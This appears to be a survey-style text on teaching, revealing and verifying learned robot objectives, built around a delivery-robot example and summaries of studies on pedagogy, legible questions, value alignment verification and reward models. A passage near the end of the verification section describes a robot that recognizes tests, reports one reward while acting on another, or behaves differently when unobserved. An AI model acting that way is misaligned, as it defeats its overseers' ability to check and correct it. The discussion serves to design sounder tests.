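A reward is harder to exaggerate safely than a goal. Suppose the delivery robot is on a floor with one muddy cell and a detour that adds 4 steps. It would normally cross the mud, for a total of −8, but it takes the detour, for −9, to show that mud carries a penalty. A literal observer concludes that the penalty is at least 4 per muddy cell, when it is really 3. She will then wrongly expect the robot to go around three muddy cells when the detour adds 10 steps. If she later sees it cross the mud on the first floor, only a penalty of exactly 4 fits both runs. If the first detour had added 6 steps, no penalty value would fit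 both.

Under Ho and colleagues' formula, the robot would not have chosen this display. Suppose the watcher thinks that the costs 1, 3 and 5 are equally likely and re-weights them as the forgiving learner did earlier, with λ = 1. After the 4-step detour, her belief in the true cost of 3 falls from 33 to 26 percent, while her belief in a cost of 5 rises to 71 percent. The display looks successful only if the goal is the vaguer one of convincing her that mud is bad, since her belief that mud costs at least 3 rises from 67 to 96 percent. Exaggeration makes the message clearer when there are two doors, because it takes the robot further from the wrong one, but an estimate of a cost can be wrong in either direction, and exaggeration pushes the watcher past the right value.

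An observer who knows that the robot exaggerates can correct for it. If she knows it will give up as much as 2 points of reward to exaggerate, she can correctly infer from the 4-step detour only that the penalty for mud is at least 2 points. She could have inferred the same from the robot's ordinary 2-step detour. She can learn more from knowing that somebody chose the example.

### What a chosen example implies

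Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths (2014), in *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning*, model a teacher and a learner who each take the other's reasoning into account:

P(teacher shows d | h) ∝ P(learner believes h | d)^α

P(learner believes h | d) ∝ P(teacher shows d | h) × P(h)

Here d is an example, h is what the teacher wants to convey, and a larger α means the teacher chooses the best example more reliably. In an illustration from Ho and colleagues, the concept is "even numbers". The sets {2, 2, 2} and {2, 18, 202} could both come from a random draw of even numbers, but a helpful teacher would avoid the first because a learner might think the concept is "the number 2".

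Suppose the delivery robot can show one run, either on the floor where going around the mud adds 2 steps or on the one where it adds 4. The watcher knows about both floors and again thinks the penalty for mud could be 1, 3 or 5. She sees the robot take the 2-step detour.

| What she assumes about the run | Cost 1 | Cost 3 | Cost 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody chose it | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| A teacher chose it, with α = 1 | 0% | 60% | 40% |
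| A teacher always chooses the best run | 0% | 100% | 0% |

A watcher who takes the run literally can rule out only a cost of 1. But if mud cost 5, a good teacher would have shown the other floor, where a detour would have revealed that cost immediately. A watcher who expects good teaching therefore concludes that mud costs 3. She learns this from one run, while a literal learner needs two, and the robot moves as it normally would.

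### Showing and doing

Ho and colleagues (2016) tested whether people demonstrate as such a model predicts. In their model, a teacher assumes a literal observer and tends to choose the trajectory most likely to lead that observer to the true reward. In the first experiment, 59 people moved through a grid with three possible goals. About half were told only to reach the goal they were given. The others were told to show a partner where it was, and their bonus depended on how well the partner did. On the trials where the model predicted a difference, the people who were showing took the clearer approach 1.82 times out of 3 on average, compared with 1.05 for the others (p < 0.001). The people who were showing also swerved more on the way to the third goal, which the model had not predicted.

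In the second experiment, 58 people crossed a grid with three colors of tile, each of which was either safe or took away 2 points. People who were showing wandered over different safe colors and stepped back and forth between them. They revisited cells 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 for those who were just doing the task. Both groups earned about the same number of points because extra steps on safe tiles had no penalty, so the showing runs were longer than necessary but still consistent with the true rewards. A standard IRL program, which treated the demonstrator as only doing the task, learned the true rewards better from the showing runs. The delivery robot would be penalized for each extra step, and a literal watcher might take its pacing as a sign that those cells are rewarding.

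For the 2018 paper, Ho and colleagues showed these 464 runs to new people, who judged which colors were safe. Half of the observers were told, truthfully or not, that the demonstrator was trying to show them. Watching a showing run multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 1.5, and being told about the intention multiplied them by 1.14 (p < 0.05). These are increases in odds, although the paper describes them as increases in accuracy. If accuracy started at 70 percent, the first effect would raise it to about 78 percent and the second to about 73 percent.

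Telling observers that somebody was showing also raised their confidence by 3.6 points out of 100, slightly more than a better demonstration did (3.3 points), but it improved their accuracy much less. The instruction may have worked simply by making them pay closer attention.

### A learner that expects informative examples

Brown and Niekum built the expectation of good teaching into a learning program, Bayesian Information-Optimal IRL (BIO-IRL). It scores each candidate reward R by how well it explains the demonstrations D in two respects:

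P(D | R) ∝ e^(−λ × gap(D, R)) × product of P(action | state, R) over the actions shown

The product is the usual test of whether the actions make sense under R. The gap measures how far D falls short of a good lesson about R. To calculate the gap, the program runs SCOT, the set-cover algorithm for choosing demonstrations, as if R were the true reward. It takes the same number of examples from SCOT as there are in D and compares how closely each set's constraints match the full set of constraints for R. It measures similarity by the angle between the constraints' boundaries. When λ is 0, the gap has no effect and BIO-IRL becomes ordinary Bayesian IRL.

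In the example with the 2-step detour, the gap is zero if mud costs 3, because a single run can establish only one of the two bounds and this run establishes one. If mud costs 5, the best run would show that the cost is at least 4, but this run shows only that it is at least 2. Counting only the bounds on mud, this gap is about 0.07. The gap hardly affects the comparison with λ = 1, but it halves the likelihood of a cost of 5 with λ = 10 and reduces that likelihood to a thousandth of its value with λ = 100.

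Brown and Niekum tested BIO-IRL on a simulated table with a bin at each corner. A ball started at one of 36 positions (the main text says 25), and the demonstrator moved it to a bin based on its preferences among the bins and the distance to each. Over 50 random rewards, BIO-IRL learned from fewer demonstrations than ordinary Bayesian IRL. But SCOT had chosen the demonstrations, and BIO-IRL also used SCOT to evaluate them, with λ set to 100. The learner therefore had an exact model of how its teacher chose demonstrations, which no passenger has. The test also didn't include unselected demonstrations, where relying so heavily on the teacher's choices could do harm.

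### When the observer is wrong about being taught

Suppose the delivery robot's mud cost is 5, and the watcher happens to see it take the 2-step detour during its morning round. If she thinks a good teacher picked this run for her, she becomes certain, wrongly, that the cost is 3. If she reads the run literally, she still gives 5 a probability of 50 percent. Now suppose the cost is 3 and a teacher did pick the run, but she doesn't realize it. This mistake only slows her down, because she stays undecided between 3 and 5 until she sees another run.

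Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, prove a general version of this. In games where both sides want the same outcome, literal interpretation is more robust to a wrong assumption about the other side, because a teacher who plans for a literal learner is choosing what helps that learner most. Their experiments with human data supported this and suggested that performance is sensitive to the assumption of teaching. In Ho and colleagues' experiment, though, falsely telling observers that the demonstrator was trying to show them something did not clearly make them less accurate. Perhaps people adjust their conclusions less than an ideal learner would, which would also protect them from a false assumption.

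Assuming that someone is teaching also affects what people think about things the teacher leaves out. Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues (2011) found that this assumption narrows the hypotheses children consider, so they learn the intended lesson quickly but are less likely to think of anything else. A watcher who sees a lesson entirely about mud may conclude that the robot doesn't care about carpet. That inference is useful if the designers left carpet out because it doesn't matter, but harmful if they forgot about it.

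Some exaggeration is worthwhile when a robot reaches across a table. The person needs to identify its goal within a second or two, there are only a few possibilities, and the robot will soon correct any wrong guess by reaching its goal. But a false belief about the penalty for mud can go uncorrected until the robot reaches a floor where it matters. To teach a reward, designers should keep the robot's behavior optimal and choose which floors to show, using legibility only to decide between equally good routes. They should choose runs that would teach the reward to a literal watcher, and should not tell her that the runs were selected unless she also knows which other floors they could have shown.

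## What should a robot show while it is still learning its objective?

A designer can choose the floors that best convey a mud penalty of 3 only if the robot already has that penalty. If the robot has to learn it from its owner, its reward is an estimate that her next answer may change. Because she is teaching the robot, she watches it to find out what it has learned, what to teach next and when she can stop.

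### What a question gives away

A robot can learn what a person wants by showing her two trajectories and asking which she prefers. Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey (2021), in *Here's What I've Learned*, point out that she also learns something about the robot from the question. She will think the robot is unsure about any feature that differs between the trajectories and has settled on any feature they share.

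In their example, a robot arm is putting away dishes. It already knows that it should stack them, but not how high above the table to carry them. The usual method picks the question whose answer should teach the robot most. The robot might ask the person to choose between a motion that carries the dishes low and stacks them and one that keeps them so high that they never reach the stack. The large difference in height makes the answer useful, but the person wrongly concludes that the robot doesn't know it should stack the dishes.

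To predict such conclusions, Habibian and colleagues summarize what the robot has learned in a list, z. It contains the average and the standard deviation of each feature over the trajectories that the robot might choose under its current belief. They assume that people expect questions to resemble this list:

P(question | z) ∝ e^(−‖(μ, σ) − z‖²)

Here μ and σ are the averages and standard deviations of the features in the trajectories shown. The person uses her last few questions to judge which z is likely, and the robot picks the question with the highest value of

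information the robot expects to gain + λ × her belief in the true z

When λ is 0, this is the usual method. When λ is very large, the robot cares only about revealing what it has learned.

Suppose the robot is sure about stacking and thinks the person is equally likely to want an average height of 0.2 or 0.8. The person thinks there is a 50% chance that the robot knows about stacking. The table assumes that she cares equally about height and stacking and answers somewhat randomly. It leaves out the formula's normalization over all possible questions.

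| The two trajectories | Expected gain | Her belief that it knows to stack | Sum, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low and stacked, or high throughout and not stacked | 0.05 bits | 38% | 0.43 |
| Both stacked, with the same average height | 0 bits | 62% | 0.62 |
| Both stacked, one carried low and one high until the end | 0.03 bits | 62% | 0.65 |

The robot asks the third question. It would prefer the first only if λ were below about 0.07.

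Habibian and colleagues present the second question as the most revealing. By their formula, though, the third is also more revealing if the person has to judge whether the robot is unsure about height as well, because two equal average heights have no spread. So asking and showing conflict less than their example suggests.

The balance also shifts during the lesson, because each answer leaves the robot less to learn and so shrinks the first term. The paper proves that the robot gradually turns to purely revealing questions, provided the person's preferences stay fixed and her answers are consistent with them.

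### What revealing costs

In simulations with 100 users, each answering 20 questions, a robot that asked only revealing questions learned about as slowly as one that asked random questions. The users rarely answered "I don't know", so their answers were probably clear but easy to predict. Purely informative questions revealed no more about the robot to the users than random ones did. With λ = 1, the robot learned as fast as with informative questions and revealed as much about itself as with revealing ones. How much it revealed is partly a result of the simulation's design, because the simulated users interpreted questions exactly as the robot assumed.

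Real people can also tell from such questions what a robot is unsure about. In an online study, Habibian and colleagues showed 50 people sets of three revealing questions from a robot arm that was unsure about one or two of its three features. People correctly rated the robot as less sure about those features (p < 0.001). The study didn't compare these questions with any other kind.

Ten people then taught a real arm three tasks in person, answering eight questions per task from a purely informative robot and eight from one that mixed both aims. They found the mixed questions easier to answer and more revealing. How well the final behavior matched their wishes did not differ significantly between the two robots (p = 0.233), but ten people are too few to rule out that the robot learned moderately less well from the mixed questions. The reported tests have 78 degrees of freedom, so the analysis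 must have treated several answers from the same person as independent.

The strongest evidence comes from a study of another ten people. In a sorting task, the researchers prevented the robot from ever learning which cup to pick up. After 12 informative questions, people were undecided about everything, including the shelf, which the robot had learned. After 12 mixed questions, they recognized that it had learned everything except the cup (p < 0.001). In a stacking task, people could stop teaching and deploy the robot whenever they thought it was ready. It was usually ready after two to four questions, but people kept going through all 12 when the questions were informative and typically stopped after about six when they were mixed. Mixed questions may therefore save the person time overall, even if each one teaches the robot slightly less, because she knows when to stop.

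These tests didn't include a robot that was sure of something false. If it were convinced that cups belong on the wrong shelf, both trajectories in a revealing question would use that shelf. The person would notice the mistake, but neither answer would correct it, so she would have to demonstrate the right shelf herself.

### Guesses during a demonstration

In *Nonverbal Robot Feedback for Human Teachers*, Huang, Huang and colleagues (2019) have the robot show what it has learned while a person demonstrates, so she doesn't have to interrupt the lesson to test it. When she picks up an object to sort, the robot indicates the bin where it expects her to put it, moving faster when it is more confident.

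Huang's thesis describes a study in which 87 people online were asked to teach a virtual learner two rules. Objects in an inner ring go into the nearest bin, and objects in an outer ring go into the bin with the same shape. Huang reports that the effect of showing the learner's guesses depended on what was wrong with the learner.

| Learner at the start | Effect of guesses on what it learned |
|---|---|
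| No preference among rules | no difference |
| Strongly expects every object to go into the nearest bin | learned more |
| Can't take shape into account | learned less |

People who saw the second learner guess wrongly gave it more examples from the outer ring, which it needed. They did the same for the third learner. No number of examples could teach it a rule about shape, but people ended up with a more accurate idea of what it could do. Everyone first taught without seeing guesses, so practice may have contributed to the improvement, but practice alone wouldn't explain why only one of the three learners benefited.

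People also have to recognize that the robot is showing a guess. In one test, 17 people taught a real robot that showed its guess only by turning its head toward the bin it expected. Nine understood what this meant, and only their teaching improved. Others mistook the movement for a nod. Hardly anyone noticed that the head moved at different speeds, which was how the robot showed its confidence. A viewer who misses that signal may treat a tentative guess as a firm belief.

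### Correcting a passing estimate

Suppose the delivery robot has learned from its owner that crossing mud is as bad as 2 to 10 extra steps, with every value equally likely. Its average estimate is 6, so it goes around the mud when the detour adds 4 steps. The owner, whose true value is 3, decides that the robot's estimate is too high. To lower it, she demonstrates crossing the mud even where the detour adds only 2 steps. If the robot assumes that this is her true preference, it concludes that the penalty is at most 2. The robot was never sure that the penalty was high, and it considered 3 possible until her demonstration led it to rule that value out.

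It is unclear how often people overcorrect like this, but a recent study shows that their corrections differ from ordinary demonstrations. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) starts with a robot that has watched people carry a mug of coffee across a table. If the mug passed a laptop at widely varying distances, either the demonstrators didn't care about the laptop or they weren't paying attention to it. The robot compares the variation in each feature with what it would expect if people were paying attention to it. It then names the features that people seem to have neglected and asks for demonstrations that focus on them.

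Twelve people gave a real robot arm further demonstrations under three conditions. The researchers told them every goal of the task in advance and made sure the robot named the right feature, so the study didn't test the robot's detection method.

| What the robot did before asking | Change in normalized reward |
|---|---|
| Gave no context | −0.018 |
| Showed how it would currently move | −0.016 |
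| Named the feature it was unsure about | +0.021 |

Showing the current behavior was no better than giving no context, and people often misjudged which feature was the problem. A single movement reflects the robot's estimates for all the features at once, without showing which are uncertain. The researchers don't describe choosing the movement to show what the robot had yet to learn, so a better example might have helped more. Five people liked the explanation best and five preferred the movement, which some found easier to correct than an abstract statement.

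The benefit of naming the feature depended on the robot giving that feature more weight, and the others less, when it learned from the new demonstrations. Without this weighting, the same demonstrations lowered the reward by 0.017. When Merker and colleagues applied the weighting in all three conditions, the differences between them were no longer significant.

The demonstrations suggest why the weighting matters. When the robot asked about its distance from people, its distance from the laptop varied 3.4 times as much as when it gave no context. Participants were following instructions to focus on one feature, but a robot that took these movements as complete demonstrations would learn that the laptop hardly matters. Participants were also confused about how to demonstrate the named feature. When the robot asked about the laptop, some kept the mug as far from it as possible, while others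 moved the mug closer to show what distance was safe.

### How this person teaches

*Enabling Robots to Infer how End-Users Teach and Learn through Human-Robot Interaction* uses the example of a robot learning which screws count as short to show how a robot can infer a person's way of teaching. Suppose a person points to a 4-centimeter short screw. The limit is about 4 centimeters if she is deliberately picking the longest short screw, but it could be much higher if she is picking short screws at random.

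The robot assigns a probability to every combination of limit and teaching style, and updates these probabilities after each example. If she next points to a 2-centimeter screw, she is probably picking at random, because someone marking the limit would have stayed near 4 centimeters. In simulations, robots using this method sorted more screws correctly than robots that assumed everyone taught in the same style. This was true even when the robot started out wrong about how common each style was, though it then needed several examples to catch up.

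The delivery robot could include a style in which people exaggerate their corrections. A penalty of 3 would then remain possible after its owner overcorrects it, but a designer has to think of this style first.

### Showing only what is settled

In *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning* (Mirenzi and Admoni, 2027), the person chooses the comparisons. A robot that asks its own two-answer questions can expect to gain at most one bit of information from each. If it thinks the penalty for mud is between 2 and 10, its best question is whether its owner prefers crossing the mud to a 6-step detour, because either answer halves the range. An owner who knows that the penalty is 3 can instead show that she prefers crossing the mud to a 4-step detour, which narrows the range to between 2 and 4 and so gives the robot two bits.

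She loses this advantage if her idea of what the robot has learned is out of date. Suppose a colleague has already taught the robot that the penalty is between 2 and 4. If she doesn't know this, she may waste her turn on the same comparison. The robot therefore begins by showing her a pair of trajectories and marking the one it has learned to prefer, which Mirenzi and Admoni call an *understanding statement*.

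The robot chooses the pair by estimating what she thinks it knows. Psychologists call reasoning about what others believe about one's own mind "second-order theory of mind", hence "ToM-2". Showing that it prefers crossing the mud to an 8-step detour would correct a quarter of her outdated range. Showing the same for a 4-step detour would correct three quarters, so the robot chooses the second pair.

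The robot considers only statements that hold under every reward it has not ruled out. It would not state a preference between crossing three muddy cells and taking an 8-step detour, because penalties of 2 and 4 lead to different routes. This rule should help keep people from correcting temporary estimates. In the human study, however, the program generated both pictures in each pair from the robot's average belief, so people could still mistake the preferred picture for the robot's final plan.

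In that study, 101 people taught a simulated robot where to put a fork, a knife and a cup around a plate. They took turns with a simulated teacher whose lessons they couldn't see. The robot ended up closer to the true reward when it chose statements by this method than when it made none (p = 0.006) or summarized its average belief (p = 0.018). The effects were small. The larger one was 0.30 standard deviations of the differences within individuals. If those differences follow a normal distribution, about 62 percent of people would do better with the statements than without them.

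This final score also includes what the simulated teacher taught. On the improvement from people's own turns alone, the chosen statements still did better than no statements (p = 0.038), but not significantly better than the simple summaries (p = 0.476). Working out what the teacher believes may therefore help her little more than just telling her what the robot has learned.

In simulations, learning took about half as many rounds when a teacher with perfect knowledge of the robot chose the comparisons as when the robot chose them. The human study included two conditions in which the robot chose the comparisons, but Mirenzi and Admoni don't analyze them in the paper, so it doesn't show whether real teachers have the same advantage.

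## How can a few tests check that a learned objective is right?

After teaching the delivery robot, its owner has to decide whether to let it work unsupervised. She knows which routes she wants, but not which penalty for mud the robot has learned. To find out, she needs to test it on floors where the wrong penalty would lead to a different route from the right penalty.

Suppose the right penalty is 3 and the robot works on its four original floors, each with one muddy cell. Robots that had learned other penalties would behave as follows.

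| Penalty learned | Detour adds 2 | Detour adds 4 | Detour adds 6 | Detour adds 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | through (wrong) | through | through | through |
| 3 | around | through | through | through |
| 5 | around | around (wrong) | through | through |
| 7 | around | around (wrong) | around (wrong) | through |

If the robot learned a penalty of 5, its owner could watch it a hundred times on the floors with detours of 6 and 8 steps and never see a mistake. The floors with detours of 2 and 4, which were enough to teach a perfect learner, are also enough for the test. A penalty below 2 causes a mistake on the first, and a penalty above 4 causes a mistake on the second. The owner's job is easier than a learner's because she only has to compare the robot's routes with the ones she wants, and she can stop at the first mistake.

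Short tests are valuable because somebody has to judge the results. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of roughly 150 works on verification in robot learning, describes human judgments as costly and sparse. But automatic checks often have to infer from imperfect sensors whether the robot has done a physical task correctly.

### What a robot has to get right

Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021), in *Value Alignment Verification*, set out to design a kind of driver's test that a person could give to any robot. They count a robot with policy π as aligned to within ε if

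V\*(s) − V^π(s) ≤ ε in every state s

V\*(s) is the highest total reward anyone could expect from state s onward, and V^π(s) is the total the robot can expect. Both totals use the person's reward, so the definition concerns the robot's behavior, not the reward values it learned. When ε is zero, the alignment is exact. A robot that learned a penalty of 2.5 is exactly aligned on the four floors.

The condition covers every state, so a robot that does well on average can still fail it because of one bad mistake. Whether a robot meets the condition also depends on the environment. On the four floors, the robot that learned 5 makes one mistake, taking a route worth −9 instead of one worth −8, so it is aligned to within 1. On a floor with three muddy cells and a detour that adds 14 steps, it would take the detour for −19 instead of crossing the mud for −14, so its shortfall would be 5.

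A test can pass a misaligned robot (a *false positive*) or fail an aligned one (a *false negative*). Brown, Schneider and colleagues look for the smallest test that keeps both error rates below chosen limits.

### When a short test is exact

They prove that a short test can avoid both errors if the robot is rational, meaning it always picks the best action under its own reward, and if that reward is a weighted sum of the same features as the person's. The acceptable weights are then those that satisfy a set of half-space constraints, such as the two bounds on the penalty for mud. The tester can ignore every constraint that the others imply.

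The theorem covers several kinds of question.

| What the robot reveals | How the tester uses it |
|---|---|
| Its weights | checks them against all the constraints at once |
| Its reward in chosen states | works out the weights, then checks them |
| Its estimates of future reward | works out the rewards, then the weights |
| Its preference between two trajectories | checks one constraint with each pair |

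The delivery robot's owner could ask it for its mud penalty or give it two preference questions. The robot should prefer the seven-step detour to the five-step path through mud, and the muddy path to the nine-step detour.

Brown, Schneider and colleagues prove that a test that asks only about the robot's actions can never be exact. One reason is that two options can tie. A robot with a mud penalty of exactly 4 is indifferent on the floor with the 4-step detour, so it might cross the mud during the test and go around it the next day. If its owner asked for its preference, it would report that the routes are equal. In a more extreme case, a robot whose reward is zero everywhere is indifferent between all actions, so it could get every answer right by luck and then do anything.

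Ties don't matter for a robot that always takes the same action in the same state, so its owner could get an exact answer by checking every state. That test would no longer be short, and *Aligning Robot Navigation Behaviors with Human Intentions and Preferences* (2024) points out that tasks such as driving often have far too many states for it.

### Choosing which actions to check

Many robots can't report weights or preferences, so Brown, Schneider and colleagues also studied three tests that use only actions. The first discards constraints already implied by others and checks the robot's action in the states that the remaining constraints come from. The second uses SCOT, the set-cover algorithm, to choose whole trajectories and checks the robot's actions along them. The third checks the robot's actions in critical states, where the best action is much better than the average one.

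The tests differ even on the delivery robot's four floors. Suppose four misaligned robots have penalties of 1, 5, 7 and 9, and the critical-state test uses the two floors where the choice matters most.

| Test | Questions | Misaligned robots that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 1 | none |
| Preferences | 2 | none |
| Actions behind the constraints | 2 floors | none |
| SCOT | 2 floors | none |
| Critical states | 2 floors | those with penalties of 1 and 5 |

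The better route earns 1 more than the alternative under the owner's reward on the floors with detours of 2 and 4, 3 more on the floor with a detour of 6, and 5 more on the floor with a detour of 8. The critical-state test therefore selects the last two floors, and its false-positive rate is 50 percent. Lowering the threshold for a critical state would add the other two floors and catch all four robots, but the test would then need twice as many floors as the other tests. The test does catch the robots with penalties of 7 and 9, whose mistakes lose the most reward. If the owner can tolerate a shortfall of 1, the robots that pass are acceptable on these floors.

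Brown, Schneider and colleagues compared the tests in a wide range of simulated grid worlds. Panigrahi and Patnaik (2022), in *[Re] Value Alignment Verification*, then reimplemented the methods from scratch and extended them to robots with more actions and to rewards that are not weighted sums of features. They report that the tests were highly accurate with few questions and had low rates of false positives and false negatives. This is good evidence that the methods work as described. Unlike a robot's owner, however, Panigrahi and Patnaik knew the true rewards of the simulated agents they tested.

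### When the person isn't sure what she wants

So far, the example has assumed that the owner knows the right penalty is 3. Most people couldn't give a number, but they can say which of two routes they prefer. Brown, Schneider and colleagues also used a driving simulator to build tests for people whose values are implicit in this way. When they piloted a six-question test on their own preferences, it was 72 percent accurate. That is modest given that they knew exactly how the test worked, and the pilot doesn't show how accurate the test would be for other people.

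The questions that best expose a wrong objective are also the hardest for a person to answer, because the options are nearly tied. Suppose the owner builds two floors with ten muddy cells in a row. The robot should go around if the detour adds 29 steps and cross if it adds 31. A robot that does both has a penalty between 2.9 and 3.1, a much narrower range than the original four floors allow. But on each floor, the two routes differ by only 1 point out of about 40. Few people could say which they prefer, and if the owner answers wrongly, she will fail a robot that learned exactly what she wanted.

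She can avoid this by accepting a small shortfall and leaving out questions where the two answers are almost equally good. The robot's penalty may then be wrong, but the error will make its behavior only slightly worse for her on the floors she has considered.

Floors like these are useful because they test more than one building. Brown, Schneider and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a tester who can design the environments can verify alignment across an infinite set of environments with only two. An engineer can design environments in a simulator, but the owner of a real robot would have to rebuild her corridors to do the same.

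### Comparing a trajectory with an altered one

Many robots learn their reward as a neural network, which has no short list of weights to check against constraints. A person can still give the network a trajectory and see what reward it assigns. Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert (2024), in *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories*, propose showing people part of a trajectory the agent took and an altered version that starts in the same state, with the average reward per step for each. If a car gets a reward of 4 for driving straight and 2 for swerving, a viewer can guess that the reward function penalizes swerving.

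They produce the altered version in two ways. The first, *deviate and continue*, makes the agent leave its original path for three steps and then follow its usual policy. The second adapts *Monte Carlo tree search*, which game-playing programs use to choose moves. It tries many sequences of actions, finishes each one with random actions, and spends more time on those that lead to good pairs. Both methods start from every state in the original trajectory and keep the best pair they find.

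Six criteria determine which pair is best:

- the two average rewards differ a lot
- the trajectories are otherwise similar
- the pair differs from those already shown
- it starts where the choice of action matters
- the altered version has a high reward, so that an agent might plausibly choose it
- both trajectories are short

The program scales each criterion to between 0 and 1, then takes a weighted sum. The criteria often conflict. For example, a large difference in reward usually requires a longer or less similar alteration.

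The averages can be misleading. On the floor with a 4-step detour, the delivery robot crosses the mud in five steps for a total of −8, an average of −1.6. The detour takes nine steps and totals −9, an average of −1. The robot prefers to cross the mud because that total is higher, but a viewer who compared the averages would think it preferred the detour. Cutting both trajectories to five steps, as the search method does, wouldn't help, because the detour would still average −1 and the viewer wouldn't see its last four steps.

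### How well a simulated observer learned the reward

Wehner and colleagues tested their method in a small grid world where an agent rescues seven people from a burning building. The true reward was 10 for each person rescued and 1 for each step spent using a fire extinguisher. A program learned a reward from 1,000 expert runs. Another neural network took the place of a human observer. It was trained on 800 pairs, described by 46 features such as the number of people rescued, and learned to predict the rewards of new trajectories.

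The predictions correlated with the learned reward at no more than 0.60, so they accounted for at most 36 percent of its variation. The observer learned most from the pairs found by tree search, less from deviate and continue (p < 0.001), and much less from random alterations. Tree search took about 15 seconds to find a pair, compared with about 5 for deviate and continue. When Wehner and colleagues replaced the observer with a simpler one that could only add up weighted features, correlations fell to between 0.1 and 0.4 and deviate and continue became the better method, so the best way to alter a trajectory depends on the observer.

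The neural network learned most when the program gave a high weight to the difference in reward. Giving a high weight to short trajectories had little effect, but people may need short examples more than a network does, because they can keep only a few changes in mind at once. No people took part in the study, and nobody would look at 800 pairs.

The study also measured how well the observer could predict the learned reward, not whether the observer could find errors in it. A pair with a large difference in reward may reveal no error. For instance, robots with mud penalties of 3 and 5 both give a much lower reward to a route through ten muddy cells than to a clean one of the same length. A viewer could find the error by dividing the difference by ten, but only if she knows the scale of the reward. Wehner and colleagues knew the true reward, so they could have given observers one accurate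 and one flawed reward and counted how often the observers recognized the flawed one. That experiment would be closer to what the robot's owner needs.

There is some evidence that people benefit from seeing alternatives. When Amitai, Septon and Amir tested whether people understood agents' preferences, participants who saw both the outcomes of alternative actions and a breakdown of the expected reward did significantly better.

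### Is the reward wrong, or the planning?

When a robot fails a test of its actions, its owner can't tell from the failure alone whether it learned the wrong reward or planned badly under the right one. The owner can find out by using the robot's reward to score an alternative trajectory. Suppose the robot fails by going around the mud when the detour adds 4 steps. If its reward scores crossing the mud higher, it planned badly. If its reward favors the detour, it has the wrong penalty for mud, and better planning won't help.

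With two routes, she can check this by hand. For agents with continuous controls, such as steering, *Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning* (2025) presents a program that searches for small changes to the agent's actions that increase its total reward. Other methods let the user ask about a particular alternative. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* describes one that starts with actions the user suggests, continues with the agent's policy, and compares how much each type of reward contributes to the two sequences.

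*Know your Trajectory* (2025) compares two ways of choosing which trajectory to explain. In a task where the agent swings up a jointed pendulum, one method chose a trajectory that was faster than all its alternatives. The other, which used a standard importance measure, chose a trajectory that had several faster alternatives. The paper presents the first explanation as better because it shows the agent acting optimally. The second is more useful for checking the agent, because it shows that the agent sometimes acts suboptimally.

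Alternatives can also help repair a reward that has failed. With *CREStE* (2025), a navigation system, an operator looks at places where the learned route differs from an expert's and marks alternative routes that show unwanted behavior. The program then retrains the reward with these routes as negative examples. *CRED* (2026) uses alternatives to choose questions for a person whose reward the robot is learning. It samples possible reward weights, trains a policy for each, and looks for the environment and pair of resulting trajectories that would make the person's answer most informative. An examiner could use the same approach to find situations where a plausible wrong reward would lead to the wrong behavior.

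### What passing doesn't rule out

Tests on floors without carpet can't check the robot's penalty for carpet, just as examples on those floors couldn't teach it one. The robot may also have learned the wrong feature. If all the mud in the tests is brown, a robot that avoids brown cells behaves exactly like one that avoids mud, but it would also avoid a brown rug. The proof that a short test can be exact assumes that the person and the robot use the same features, so it doesn't cover this case. To catch the mistake, the owner would have to think of testing the robot on a floor with a brown rug and no mud.

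Random tests can reveal mistakes that nobody anticipated. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) examines what independently sampled requirements can certify about a system. In the simplest case, if the robot makes no mistake on 100 floors drawn at random from those it will work on, its owner can be 95 percent confident that it fails on fewer than about 3 percent of such floors. She doesn't need to know the robot's features or assume that it is rational. But if a mud penalty of 5 led to a mistake on only one floor in 50, there would be a 13 percent chance of missing it with 100 random floors, while a single test on the floor with the 4-step detour would reveal it. It makes sense to use chosen floors for the mistakes she can foresee and random floors for the rest.

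The random sample has to resemble the robot's future work, and the person judging it has to notice what goes wrong. *Alignment via Generalization* leaves coverage and shared blind spots to be solved separately. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) cites a more general result, that a finite number of observations usually can't prove that a property holds over an unlimited range of inputs. The exact tests are still valid because they apply to restricted settings where a few answers determine all the others.

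All these tests also assume that the robot behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. If it can recognize the test, it could report a penalty of 3 and act on a penalty of 5. This can happen without any intent to deceive. For example, if engineers retrain a robot until it passes on the same two floors, it might learn those two routes as exceptions and keep a penalty of 5 everywhere else. A short, fixed test is especially easy to pass this way.

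The owner can make this harder by changing the floors without changing what they test. Detours of 4 and 8 steps around two muddy cells check the same bounds on the penalty as detours of 2 and 4 steps around one. She could also include these floors in the robot's ordinary rounds so they don't look like a test. But if the robot behaves differently only when she is in the building, she will find out only by checking the record of a run made while she was away.

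## Can chosen examples reveal what a language model or agent was trained to pursue?

The delivery robot's objective comes down to two penalties, one for steps and one for mud. When developers train a language model, the program behind a chatbot, the objective is usually a second neural network, often with billions of parameters. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, describe the usual procedure:

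1. People read two answers to the same *prompt*, the text that a user typed, and pick the better one.
2. Developers use these choices to train a *reward model*, which takes a prompt and an answer and outputs one score.
3. They then adjust the language model by reinforcement learning so that its answers get higher scores.

In step 2, the reward model learns to predict people's choices with this formula:

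P(people prefer A to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(score of A − score of B)))

If the scores are equal, the prediction is 50 percent. A lead of 1 gives 73 percent, and a lead of 2.3 gives 91 percent. Adding 5 to the score of every answer to a prompt would not change these predictions, so a viewer can't interpret a score of 4 without seeing how another answer to the same prompt scored.

For language models, the examples are texts instead of trajectories, and nobody has a complete list of the features that might count. One answer can be longer, warmer, more confident and more accurate than another all at once, so a preference for it may not show which feature mattered. The language model is also a separate system from the reward model. If the reward model gives high scores to some odd kind of answer that the language model never produced in training, the language model could not have learned to produce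 it. The language model may also have learned habits that scored well on the training prompts and kept them on other prompts where they would score badly. Examples of what the reward model prefers therefore show what developers trained the language model toward, but finding out what it learned requires examples of its own behavior.

### Two answers that differ in one way

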